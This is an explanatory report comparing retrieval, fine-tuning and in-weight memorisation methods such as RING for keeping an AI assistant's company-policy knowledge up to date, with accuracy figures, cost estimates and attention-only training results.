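*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses no external index. It gives the model two sets of internal components, one with its original weights and one that memorises the documents. A small router chooses between them for each token. The model learns to write out a relevant fragment from memory, then answer from it.

The researchers tested RING on about 170,000 news articles from 2025. On English questions, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 35% with RING, 27% after full fine-tuning and 40% with the best retrieval system. With 14 billion parameters, it scored 41% with RING and 38% with the same retrieval system. On the smaller model, RING began replying after 0.4 seconds and the retrieval system after 4.1 seconds. But RING's reply starts with the remembered fragment, which can be about 200 tokens long, so the user waits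 longer than 0.4 seconds for the answer.

RING also resisted forgetting. As the researchers added articles in stages, the score for full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to 12%, while RING's stayed above 30%. Adding or removing an article still requires more training, and Xu and colleagues consider RING less suitable for fast-changing sources.

RING also poses a problem for grounding checks, because the model writes the fragment itself and may paraphrase or distort the original article. Checking the answer against that fragment would only establish that two parts of the model's output agreed. To check the answer properly, the platform would need the real article, and therefore the external index that RING removes.

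All these comparisons measure accuracy, but not how well each method handles permissions, deletion or auditing. RING's developers acknowledge that knowledge stored in weights is harder to trace and remove.

### Dividing knowledge between training and retrieval

Developers who train a model from scratch can also choose how much text to use for training and how much to leave in an index. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then tested them with indexes of different sizes.

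One indexed token per model parameter was typically enough for retrieval to reach 91% of its largest measured gain in the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Smaller models gained more by this measure, but larger models gained more in accuracy on most of the multiple-choice sets.

Retrieving text that the models had already seen in training also helped. For models with at least 728 million parameters, an index of familiar text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from an index of new text. A company that trains its policies into a model may therefore still benefit from retrieving them. But these experiments used fixed collections and didn't test what happens when the index contradicts what the model learned.

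The models in these comparisons are small or date from 2025 or earlier. A current frontier model would probably be better at combining several retrieved facts, which was plain retrieval's main weakness. But outdated documents could still mislead it, as they misled GPT-5.5.

### What a hundred edits a month would cost

Suppose the company makes 100 policy edits a month and its employees ask 10,000 questions. *RIT-RAG* (2026), which presents a method for searching long documents, gives a cost of 0.2 to 0.5 cents per question for ordinary RAG. At that rate, the company would pay $20 to $50 a month for answers.

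Both methods also need testing. An edit to the index mainly affects questions that retrieve the changed passages, so suppose the company asks ten test questions after each edit. Retraining can alter any answer, so suppose it asks 1,000 questions each time. Checking an answer against the current policy with RT4CHART and GPT-4o mini costs about one cent. If the check wrongly flags 10% of good answers, and a person spends a minute on each flagged answer, the monthly costs are roughly as follows.

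| Updates | Test answers | Automated checks | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, after every edit | 1,000 | $10 | 1.7 hours |
| Retraining once a week (4 times) | 4,000 | $40 | 6.7 hours |
| Retraining once a day (30 times) | 30,000 | $300 | 50 hours |
| Retraining after every edit | 100,000 | $1,000 | 167 hours |

Retrieval would cost $30 to $60 a month, excluding the cost of embedding the changed passages and running the index, and would take less than two hours of staff time. A full monthly test of the retrieval system would add $10 and 1.7 hours. Daily retraining would cost at least $300 a month and take more than a week of someone's work, even if the training and the model's answers were free.

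Which method costs less depends on how many questions employees ask. Retrieval adds a cost to every question, so it would match the $300 cost of daily retraining at somewhere between 58,000 and 145,000 questions a month. Above that, retraining might cost less if training were cheap and staff time weren't counted. Weekly retraining is already close to retrieval in computing costs, but employees could get the old hotel limit for a week after it changes.

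These estimates also leave out the cost of wrong answers. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) includes the cost of repeated attempts and human corrections in its comparison. On questions about manuals, retrieval's higher accuracy saved more than its extra processing cost, mainly by reducing human work.

If the company switches to a better language model, it can keep its index, although it should retest the system's answers. Facts trained into the old model's weights don't carry over, so the company would have to train the new model on all current policies.

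### What retraining does better

Microsoft recommends fine-tuning for changing a model's style or behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends it for reasoning skills and for applications that need fast answers. When a collection is small enough to fit in the prompt, the guide suggests including all of it. The travel assistant's prompt could include the whole travel policy, so that a search could not separate the limit from the approval rule.

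The gain from 51 to 61 points in the comparison on nine question sets suggests that fine-tuning can also help a model use what it retrieves. Developers use the same kind of training to make models less likely to obey instructions planted in documents.

A company can teach these habits without teaching many new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the model's attention layers, the parts that determine which earlier words influence each new one. The model learned to answer questions in the required format and kept 93% accuracy on the familiar facts, but it learned only 1% of the unfamiliar ones.

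The approach also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. In a standard comparison, a judge model preferred the model's responses 39% of the time before training, 47% after attention-only training and 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. With attention-only training, accuracy on known facts fell 0.9 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning.

The company could use this method to train its assistant to answer briefly, cite the policy and always mention who must approve an exception. The $210 limit would stay in the index, where the travel office could change it without retraining the model.
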